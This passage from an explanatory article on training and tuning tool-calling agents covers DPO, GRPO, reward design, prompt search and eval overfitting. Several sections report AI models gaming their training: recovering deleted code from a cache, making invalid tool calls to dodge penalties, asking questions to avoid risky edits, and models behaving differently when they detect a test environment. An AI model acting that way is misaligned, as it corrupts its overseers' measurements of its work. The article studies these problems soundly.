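The researchers trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 12,000 of these traces, which raised its average success rate on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 32.6% to 51.2%. With only 5,000 traces it reached 44.7%, about the same as with 90,000 traces from another team's system (44.3%). Chen and colleagues conclude that clean data matters more than volume. That is plausible, but the filter may not explain the whole result, because the two datasets also differ in their tasks and in the models that produced them.

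The filter rejected many conversations because of the simulated customer. When Gemini 3 Pro played the customer, 74% of the conversations passed, compared with 38.7% for a weaker model. The weaker model often took a clarifying question to mean that the agent had finished, and ended the conversation too soon.

### Learning from one wrong turn

Unlike imitation, preference learning uses failed traces. It shows the model a bad action next to a good one. Suppose in two trials of the kettle task the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the order and gets confirmation in the same way. It then requests $64 in one trial and $82 in the other. The training example consists of the shared conversation, with the $64 request as the better action and the $82 request as the worse one.

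The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(c × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)]),

where Δ is the log-probability of an action under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant c controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the gap between the two actions widens.

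*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) applied this to a 9-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench. The system compared passing and failing traces of the same task and cut them where the agent's actions diverged. Because the point of divergence isn't always the mistake, Tang used the benchmark's notes on individual actions to discard pairs in which the passing trace had already gone wrong or the failing trace's action was correct. This removed 57% of the candidate pairs in retail and 26% in airline, and left 161 pairs across the benchmark's four domains.

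Training on those pairs raised the average reward over 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355. Most of the gain came from airline and retail, where 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Tang also used the same tasks to produce the pairs, choose the best of 16 training configurations, and measure the result, so the gain may not extend to new requests.

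Two of the failures may be more useful to other teams than the gain. In an earlier version, Tang trained the model without the planning instructions that the live harness added to its prompt, and the average reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296. In another run, both better and worse actions became less likely, but the gap between them grew very wide because the worse actions fell much further. Performance on airline and retail collapsed. A team using DPO should therefore check that Δ(better) stays above zero as well as watching the gap.

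A task that the agent never passes yields no pairs. In the telecom part of the benchmark, about half the conversations ran out of steps before the agent changed anything, so there were no good or bad changes to compare.

### The grader as reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts each task several times and the grader scores every attempt. Training makes the actions in high-scoring trials more likely and those in low-scoring trials less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct trace, but the grader has to run without human help and keep up with thousands of trials. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026), which trains agents to use the software company Atlassian's products, calculates each reward from the recorded tool calls in under a second, with no connection to the live service. The shop's database check would also be fast enough. An LLM judge that misses wrong refunds would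 be risky, because training would reinforce those refunds.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that cost by comparing each trial with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

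If the refund agent passes 3 of 8 trials, with 1 point for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each pass gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets −0.375/0.484, or about −0.77.

| Passes in 8 trials | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
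| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect. In the basic version, every token in a trial gets the same advantage, so the penalty for an $82 refund also applies to the identity check before it. This mostly evens out over many trials, because the agent checks identity in passing trials too.

### Tasks that teach nothing

When all eight trials pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the trials provide no training signal. A regression suite is therefore poor training material. If the agent passes a task 98% of the time, all eight trials will pass in 0.98⁸, or 85%, of groups. All eight trials have the same result in fewer than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50%, and in about two thirds of groups at a pass rate of 5%.

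In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that up to 80% of the prompts in their training runs gave no signal. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports a higher share for several models with low pass rates, with identical rewards in 83% to 97% of groups of four trials.

Task difficulty changes as the model improves, so a team can't solve this by sorting the tasks once before training. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model that had passed every trial of a task usually did so again in the next round, so they skipped such tasks for a round or two. They also updated the model on only the most contrasting trials of each task. With both changes, the model reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on single requests and 2.6 times as fast on longer conversations. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates new tasks during training based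 on the agent's current weaknesses.

Partial credit can also create differences within a group. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a strict pass-or-fail reward gave points to only 21 of 6,000 answers. Even an answer with a rubric score of 0.92 got nothing. With partial credit, 62% earned some reward.

But partial credit can make an agent worse if it rewards the wrong steps. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an airline support agent with an initial pass rate of 58%. With a reward only for the final outcome, the pass rate rose to 68%. When they also gave 0.3 points for each turn that looked something up and 0.1 for database changes outside the reference solution, it fell to 54%. Lookups were equally common in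 passing and failing trials. The researchers set the reward for lookups to zero, penalised database changes outside the reference solution, and altered how the algorithm combined the scores for steps and outcomes. The agent then reached 69.5%.

According to the paper's analysis, about 70% of the 14-point drop came from a different learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, though the paper's summary attributes the drop to the badly designed rewards. The calibrated rewards also beat the outcome reward by only 1.5 points on a test of 50 tasks, which is well within random variation. The shop could reasonably start by rewarding only the outcome if its agent already passes a fair share of trials, and add partial credit only for tasks the agent almost never passes.

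For tasks with no outcome that code can check, *CM2* (2026) has a language model answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each turn and uses the answers as the reward. The resulting agent scored 8 points higher on τ²-bench than one trained only by imitation.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning beats imitation is mixed. Chen and colleagues used the same checking code to filter examples for imitation and to compute the reward for reinforcement learning. Their model scored 51.2% with imitation alone, 40.7% with reinforcement learning alone, and 46.9% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning, so adding reinforcement learning made the imitation-trained model worse. They suspect the simulated customer was the cause, because they could afford only a weaker one during reinforcement learning and the model may have adapted to its quirks.

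For coding agents, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a large benefit from reinforcement learning, which doubled the score of an agent that had already learned from filtered traces, to about 39% on SWE-bench Verified. Fixing a bug doesn't require a simulated customer, which may explain part of the difference. For the refund agent, the quality of the simulated customer would matter a great deal.

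### When a metric can't serve as a reward

An eval can summarise an agent's performance well without giving each trial a useful score. Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, ran into this problem when it built a bug detector with Applied Compute, a company that trains specialised models for businesses. The model, SWE-check, reads a developer's latest changes and lists any bugs they probably introduce. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two companies chose the model's reward.

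They trained the model on past changes to public code whose bugs were already known. Precision is the share of the model's reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of the real bugs that it reports. The F-beta score combines them:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where P and R are precision and recall, each averaged over all the code changes. A β below 1 favours precision. The first versions of the model used β = 1 and annoyed the companies' own developers with false alarms, so the team switched to β = 0.5.

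Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every trial, and the obvious choice is to calculate F for each code change. But the average of those scores is not the F of the averages, and it can even favour a different model. In this invented example, two models review one change with four real bugs and another with only one:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change with four bugs | Reports 1, and it is real | Reports 4, of which 2 are real |
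| Change with one bug | Reports 4, of which 1 is real | Reports 2, of which 1 is real |
| Average precision and recall | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| F from those averages (β = 0.5) | **0.63** | 0.54 |
| Average of the two separate F scores | 0.46 | **0.53** |

Model A is better by the team's chosen metric, but training on separate F scores would push the model towards B.

A weighted sum of precision and recall doesn't have this problem, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages. The team therefore replaced F with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting point, which it calls reward linearization. The weights are the slopes of F, meaning how much F rises for a small rise in precision or recall:

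slope for precision = (1 + β²)R² / (β²P + R)²

slope for recall = (1 + β²)β²P² / (β²P + R)²

Dividing one by the other gives

weight of precision / weight of recall = R² / (β²P²).

Only this ratio matters, since multiplying the reward by a constant or adding one doesn't change which trials are better. The team settled on

reward = ½ × precision + recall.

Giving recall twice the weight of precision is consistent with choosing β = 0.5 to favour precision, because F is more sensitive to recall when recall is far enough below precision. With β = 0.5, the ratio of precision's weight to recall's is 4R²/P², which equals ½ when recall is about 35% of precision, as in a model with 60% precision and 21% recall. For that model, one more point of precision raises F by about 0.43 points, and one more point of recall raises it by about 0.87. The choice of β still helps precision, because with β = 1 precision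 would have only an eighth of recall's weight.

The approximation gets worse as the model moves away from its starting point. If recall caught up with precision, the correct ratio would be 4 instead of ½. Feng and colleagues found that the slopes didn't change drastically during their runs and kept the weights fixed, but they suggest recalculating the weights if the slopes do change drastically.

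The scoring rules for special cases also discourage false alarms. When a change contains no bugs and the model reports none, precision and recall both count as 1, so the reward is 1.5. A single false alarm on the same change reduces the reward to 0. An LLM judge also gives the model's whole list of reported bugs a 0 if it finds an entry that combines two separate problems.

### First accurate, then fast

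The team also wanted SWE-check to answer before the developer moved on. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) reports that in 538 uses of an early version, the developer moved on within ten seconds about 60% of the time. The team used data on how long developers waited to set a penalty that grows with the share who would have moved on before the answer arrived.

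Training with the penalty from the start produced a model that was very fast but missed real bugs. The team therefore trained in two phases, rewarding only accuracy in the first, much longer phase and adding the penalty in the second. Under the penalty, the model learned to write fewer unnecessary tokens and make several tool calls at once. Accuracy fell only slightly at first but more noticeably later, and the team chose the trade-off that best suited the product.

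The companies compared the trained model with Claude Opus 4.6 on F1 (F-beta with β = 1). On held-out tasks from the same source as the training data, training closed a 0.09 gap. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. The trained model is also about ten times as fast.

The model improved more on Cognition's code, so it learned something that carried over to unfamiliar bugs. But the gap of 0.29 is still wide, and a team that tested only on tasks like its training data would have concluded that the small model had caught up. The companies expect more varied training data to help.

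### Training inside the product

Tang's model got worse when its training prompt differed from the live one. Cursor tries to avoid such mismatches by training its coding model in a close copy of its product. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company runs a shadow copy of its servers so that the model uses the same tools in training as it will with customers. Each trial gets its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and a separate service controls its internet access. Cursor deliberately makes training differ from the live product in a few ways, such as checking tool arguments more strictly to teach the model precision.

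In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano gives another reason to match the training environment closely to production. A model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then it behaves differently than it will in production.

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on more code before starting reinforcement learning. Like GRPO, Cursor's method runs several trials per task, but it doesn't divide each trial's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight trials of a task pass, and one of them loses 0.01 points for untidy code. With the division, that trial gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure. Without it, the advantage is about −0.009, which is much more in proportion to the small deduction.

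Later in training, Cursor used more of the harder tasks, measuring difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model had needed. It also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It added some of these in response to behaviour that emerged during training. At one stage, for example, the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line for everything.

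| Test, in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, from Cursor engineers' own work | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |

These gains reflect both the extra training on code and the reinforcement learning. They may also partly come from practice with one harness. Kimi K2.5's developers report 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual in their own set-up, close to Composer 2's score. A gain from such practice is still useful to a company that sells only its own harness. The report also found that the model improved both on average and in the best of several attempts, so the training seems to have done more than make existing abilities more reliable.

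Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single mistake in a trace with hundreds of tool calls, where the final reward gives little information about which call was wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a short hint at that point with a list of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities of the model's next action. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The shop could do the same with a note that the customer is keeping the mugs, placed just before the $82 refund.

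Cursor also generated many more tasks for Composer 2.5, since the model was passing most of the existing ones. For some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the tests pass again. This led to two reward hacks. In one, the model found a leftover cache from a type checker, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with agents that monitor the training.

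### Users' reactions as reward

Even a faithful copy of the product lacks real users, so Cursor also trains its model on real users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call this real-time reinforcement learning in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights and runs the new version through its evals, including CursorBench. The evals don't supply the reward here, but Cursor releases the new version only if they show no significant regressions.

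The whole cycle takes about five hours. The speed matters because training works best on data from the version being trained, and older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
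| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The method also suits code better than refunds, because a programmer usually wants code that works, while a customer whose kettle arrived 41 days ago would be happy to get a refund that the policy forbids. If the shop used customer satisfaction as its reward, it would train the agent to grant such refunds.

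Cursor's model found two ways to exploit the rewards. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples. The shop would create the same loophole if it left every conversation that the agent handed to a human out of training.

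The other hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and code it never wrote couldn't lower its score, so the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Cursor saw during monitoring that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward function until the edit rate stabilised.

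## When is fine-tuning worth it, compared with changing the harness?

Unlike Cursor, the kitchen shop has only a few thousand conversations and no machine-learning staff. When a failure persists, the shop still has to choose between training the model and changing the harness again.

| | Changing the harness | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few dozen tasks to start with | Good traces for imitation, or many tasks with an automatic grader for reinforcement learning |
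| Computing | Calls to the model | Training on rented or owned processors, plus trials for reinforcement learning |
| Time for one change | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks |
| Price and speed per conversation | Longer instructions cost more | Lower and faster, if a small model can replace a large one |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the edit | The team has to infer the change from the model's behaviour |
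| Undoing a change | Delete the line | Go back to earlier weights, which also loses everything learned since |
| New base model | Test again and adjust | Train again |

In Arize's *The end of fine-tuning*, Laurie Voss argues that fine-tuning doesn't need the huge amounts of data many teams believe it does, citing OpenAI's advice that 10 examples are the minimum and that improvements show at 50 to 100. The computing for imitation can also be cheap. Voss puts the price of tuning an open-weight model at well under a dollar per million training tokens, so the shop would pay less than $90 to train three times over on 5,000 traces of 6,000 tokens each. Most of the cost is staff time spent filtering the traces and validating each new version.

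Harness changes tend to make each conversation more expensive. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote the instructions of a model that reviews an agent's tool calls. Accuracy rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, but the instructions grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens. The same growth in the refund agent's instructions would add about 1.2 cents per conversation, assuming ten model calls and a price of $1 per million tokens.

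Fine-tuning can save far more if it lets a small model replace a large one. Asplund, in *Kyle Corbitt, CEO of OpenPipe, on the future of fine-tuning LLMs*, reports savings of 90% on specific, repetitive tasks. Corbitt's company sold fine-tuning. The interview also dates from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so the figure is weak evidence about today's prices.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

The best-known case for leaving the weights alone comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves a prompt as follows:

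1. The team supplies a starting prompt and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and one for selection.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and runs the agent on three feedback tasks.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the grader, then writes a new prompt.
4. The agent attempts the same three tasks with the new prompt. If its score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
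5. When the budget of trials runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks one of these prompts at random to build on, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Suppose one refund prompt passes 14 of 20 selection tasks but fails every gift refund, while another passes only 11 but handles gifts correctly. A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would lose the second prompt's instructions for gifts. On four benchmarks, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

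### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that scores each trial against other trials of the same task. Both started from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. GRPO used 24,000 trials on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
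| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, and GRPO gained 3.7. The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" (trials) comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 trials. Counting its whole search, GEPA used about a sixth as many trials as GRPO on average.

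GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its feedback listed the documents the agent had failed to find, whereas GRPO received only a score. This feedback is GEPA's main advantage, but a team gets it only if its grader can report what went wrong. The shop's grader can, for example by reporting that the agent refunded $82 when the correct amount was $64.

GRPO might have done better with more than the 24,000 trials it was allowed, as a later study by some of the same researchers suggests. In the main comparison it also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA probably doesn't explain the gap, because Agrawal and colleagues found a similar one when they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer.

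### Later tests of prompt search

In *Simplicity Goes Far* (November 2026), Chen reran GEPA on the same six benchmarks and found similar average gains of about 11 points on both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini. But a much simpler method did almost as well. Without reading any traces, it repeatedly shows a model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt, and tests that prompt, keeping the best one. On GPT-4.1 mini, it matched GEPA's average of 61.1% with 55% fewer trials and cost $7.70 per benchmark instead of $11.34.

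GEPA kept a lead on HotpotQA, where the agent searches in several steps. Reading traces may help there because it shows which step failed, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The refund agent also works in several steps, so the shop has some reason to prefer a method that reads traces.

Chen's rerun also shows how much the set-up matters. Qwen3-8B scored 47.3% on AIME before any optimisation, well above the 38.0% it reached after GRPO in the original study. Chen didn't rerun GRPO, so the original comparison still lacks a direct replication.

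GEPA's results on newer models are mixed. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On a maths benchmark, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. It didn't help either model on HotpotQA, where it had made its largest gain in 2025. This version of HotpotQA supplied the documents, so the agent had no searches to improve. In a pilot that began with a carefully written prompt, GEPA didn't find a better one. *MAGE* (2026) similarly reports that, with 30 training examples, an ordinary fixed prompt for maths beat every optimiser of this kind that it tested.

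*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six other optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt did worse than a plain one. All six helped on one task, which required a structured format that the model could produce but didn't use by default.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a $5 test before any search. The team writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, tries them on 20 questions, and goes ahead with the search only if the best prompt gains more than two points. This threshold is too low for the shop. With 20 pass-or-fail tasks, each task is worth five points, so the best of 20 equally good prompts could easily look five or ten points better by luck. The shop should test the winner again on other tasks.

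A better prompt also can't always make up for a weak model. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to improve Claude Haiku 4.5 at checking citations, but Haiku still did worse than leading models that used the default prompt.

### Training the weights and the prompt together

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a study that Agrawal co-wrote, gave reinforcement learning far more trials. It also tested a combination called Fast-Slow Training. Every six training steps, GEPA revises a small set of prompts for the current version of the model, and reinforcement learning then trains the weights with those prompts in place. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

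| Method | Predicting a program's output | Checking hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating between the two | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Here reinforcement learning beats GEPA by a wide margin. On the programming task, reinforcement learning had used about 280,000 trials by that point, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO had in 2025. The two studies suggest that prompt search improves results faster but weight training eventually achieves better ones, at least for a small model. At the shop's price of 50 cents a trial, GEPA's average budget of 3,936 trials would cost about $2,000, and 280,000 trials would cost $140,000.

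Alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning scored only two or three points higher than reinforcement learning alone, but it reached the same accuracy with 16% to 51% fewer trials, counting those GEPA used. It also made it easier for the model to learn a new task later. After reinforcement learning on maths, the model learned almost nothing from further training on the hard claims, whereas a model trained on maths with the combined method learned about as well as an untrained one. This would matter to a shop that retrained its agent whenever the refund policy changed.

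The combination also makes the prompt and the weights depend on each other, so a team that changes either one has to test both again. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the trained model a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model, its accuracy on hard claims fell from 21.2% to 17.9%.

Another combination is to train a separate model that writes prompts for an agent whose weights stay fixed, as *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* does with GRPO. This raised answer quality on HotpotQA by 11 points but did little for maths. The method could suit a team that rents its main model and can't train it.

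### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

Renting the main model is becoming a bigger obstacle to training. OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps:

- **May 7, 2026:** organisations that had never used the service could no longer start training.
- **July 2, 2026:** the service closed to organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- **January 6, 2027:** the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

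Existing fine-tuned models will last as long as their base models. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini, among others.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company telling developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". That is plausible for formatting and tone, but it doesn't negate the gains from reinforcement learning. Running thousands of customers' private models is presumably also a burden for OpenAI.

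Other fine-tuning services are still available. In May 2026, Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Arize names Together AI as an option for open-weight models. Applied Compute, which helped train SWE-check, offers companies reinforcement learning as a service. A team with its own processors can use free software such as SkyRL, which Agrawal and colleagues used for some of their GRPO runs.

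### What survives a new base model

tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software, which its owner has to update whenever the original changes. The traces, tasks and graders survive a change of model, but the team has to repeat the training and validation. With open weights the team can at least choose when.

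A harness transfers to a new model better than fine-tuning does, though some of the benefit can be lost. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than handwritten ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), AI labs also increasingly train models to work in the labs' own harnesses, which can make the models awkward to use in other harnesses.

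### A few trainers and many tuners?

Voss sees OpenAI's withdrawal as a sign that AI companies have split into two groups. A tiny group, including Cursor and Cognition, trains models more than ever. These companies have specialist staff and a constant supply of data from their own products, such as Cursor's autocomplete feature, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Everyone else improves the harness, which Voss considers cheaper, faster, easier to inspect and more likely to remain useful when the model changes. Cognition does both, adjusting its tools and prompts and then retraining the model on the new harness.

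Voss is head of developer relations at Arize, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring agents, so the company gains if teams follow this advice. The 1%/99% split comes from a social media post and isn't a measurement. It also leaves out companies that train a small model for one narrow job with far less traffic than Cursor. Still, the advice to start with the harness fits the evidence on cost, and a team needs good evals before it can train anything.

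### Choosing for the refund agent

Most of the shop's known failures, such as those caused by the missing delivery date, call for harness changes. The harness is also the better place for rules that change. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days over Christmas, somebody can edit the policy in a minute and change it back in January. A model trained on thousands of examples of refusing refunds after 30 days might keep refusing them during the extension.

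When the agent fails at a judgment, such as working out what a customer wants to keep, the shop should first rewrite the instructions by hand and try a stronger model. If a small test with a dozen alternative prompts shows a gain that holds up on other tasks, a search with GEPA or Chen's simpler method is worth running.

Training becomes attractive when the shop has a grader it trusts and hundreds of tasks that the agent still passes only some of the time. Orders with several parcels and discounts might qualify if the agent passes, say, 40% of those trials.

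The other good reason to train is high volume. Suppose a small tuned model would cut the cost of a conversation from 20 cents to 5, and building and validating it would cost $15,000 in staff time. The shop would recover that after 100,000 conversations. At 3,000 a month, this would take nearly three years, and the shop would probably want a newer base model before then. A large marketplace with 100,000 conversations a month would break even in a month.

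The small model also has to be almost as accurate as the large one. If each failure costs $5 to sort out, three more failures per 100 conversations would cancel the saving. The small support model that Huawei's researchers trained still failed about half of its tasks, so even the marketplace shouldn't let a model like that issue refunds. It could start by training a small model to sort incoming requests, while the large model still handles those that involve money.

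## What goes wrong when an agent is tuned against its own eval?

When the shop edits its refund agent until it passes more tasks, four problems can raise the score without improving service for customers. A held-out set of tasks exposes only some of them.

| Problem | How it could happen in the shop | Would held-out tasks expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The changes fit the particular tasks | The new instructions spell out the right refund for one kettle order | Yes, unless the held-out tasks share the same quirks |
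| The team picks a lucky version | It tries ten wordings and keeps the top scorer | Yes, if the team uses them only once |
| The agent exploits the grader | It hands every case to a human because the grader passes all handovers | No, because the same grader scores them |
| The agent behaves differently in tests | It asks test customers to confirm a refund but skips this with real ones | No, because they run in the same environment |

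### Learning the tasks instead of the job

An automatic optimiser can write lessons about its tuning tasks straight into the harness. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tuned a coding agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks and then tested it on ten more. They compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and a product of their own company, RELAI-VCL, which rejects any change that breaks a task the agent already passed. With two trials per task, their percentages work out to these numbers of passes:

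| | Untuned | GEPA | Meta-Harness | RELAI-VCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tuning tasks (24 trials) | 15 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 new tasks (20 trials) | 10 | 7 | 14 | 13 |

GEPA lost three passes on the new tasks, which could easily be chance. Its prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and the added text was lessons about individual tasks. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command had finished, and did slightly better on the new tasks than the company's own method.

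In the harness search study described earlier, Wang and colleagues found a gain of about two points when they used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, but no average gain on held-out tasks.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to find out where such gains come from. They ran three search methods, including Meta-Harness, with 11 models on four benchmarks, and divided each gain on the tuning tasks into three parts:

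extra computing = old harness with the new one's computing budget − old harness

shortcuts = new harness − new harness with its shortcuts switched off

remainder = total gain − extra computing − shortcuts.

An AI agent looked for shortcuts, and a person reviewed its proposals. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing accounted for 14%. One small model gained 51 points on a maths benchmark, and about 40 of those points came from shortcuts.

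The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. For the smallest model, Meta-Harness's search produced a 503-line program that listed where objects usually are and gave fixed steps for each chore. The program completed every tuning task without calling the model.

The 54% average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the audit found shortcuts in only one of five significant gains. But in two of the other four cases, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so the part of a gain not attributed to shortcuts can also include luck and fitting that the audit missed. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the tuning gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight, and the held-out score fell in four.

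An agent's average score can also rise while it loses the ability to solve some tasks. Kim and colleagues tested a tuned text-classification harness on unfamiliar datasets. The model's first-attempt success rose slightly on two of them. But when a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, the model solved fewer tasks on every dataset than it had with the original harness.

### Shortcuts that survive held-out tasks

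LiveMath, the maths benchmark in Ding and colleagues' study, is multiple choice. In 21 of its 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was always the right answer, and all three search methods found this pattern, which the held-out questions shared. With one tuned harness, a small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions with such an option, but only 22 of the 71 without one. Its overall score of about 60% could be mistaken for mathematical ability that carried over to new questions.

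The shop could easily make the same mistake. If the task writer makes every customer with an invalid claim threaten a bad review, the tuned agent may learn to refuse anyone who makes that threat. Those refusals would also score well on held-out tasks by the same writer.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such shortcuts by changing a benchmark's format while keeping its tasks the same. One test used *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro for which experts audited every task. When the researchers changed the layout of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output, one tuned harness's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81. The test had only 21 tasks with five trials each, so this was a drop from nine extra passes to four. On 208 invented bookkeeping tasks with planted shortcuts, the same tuning method's gain fell from 11.7 points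 to 3.0 once the researchers removed the shortcuts.

### The luckiest of ten versions

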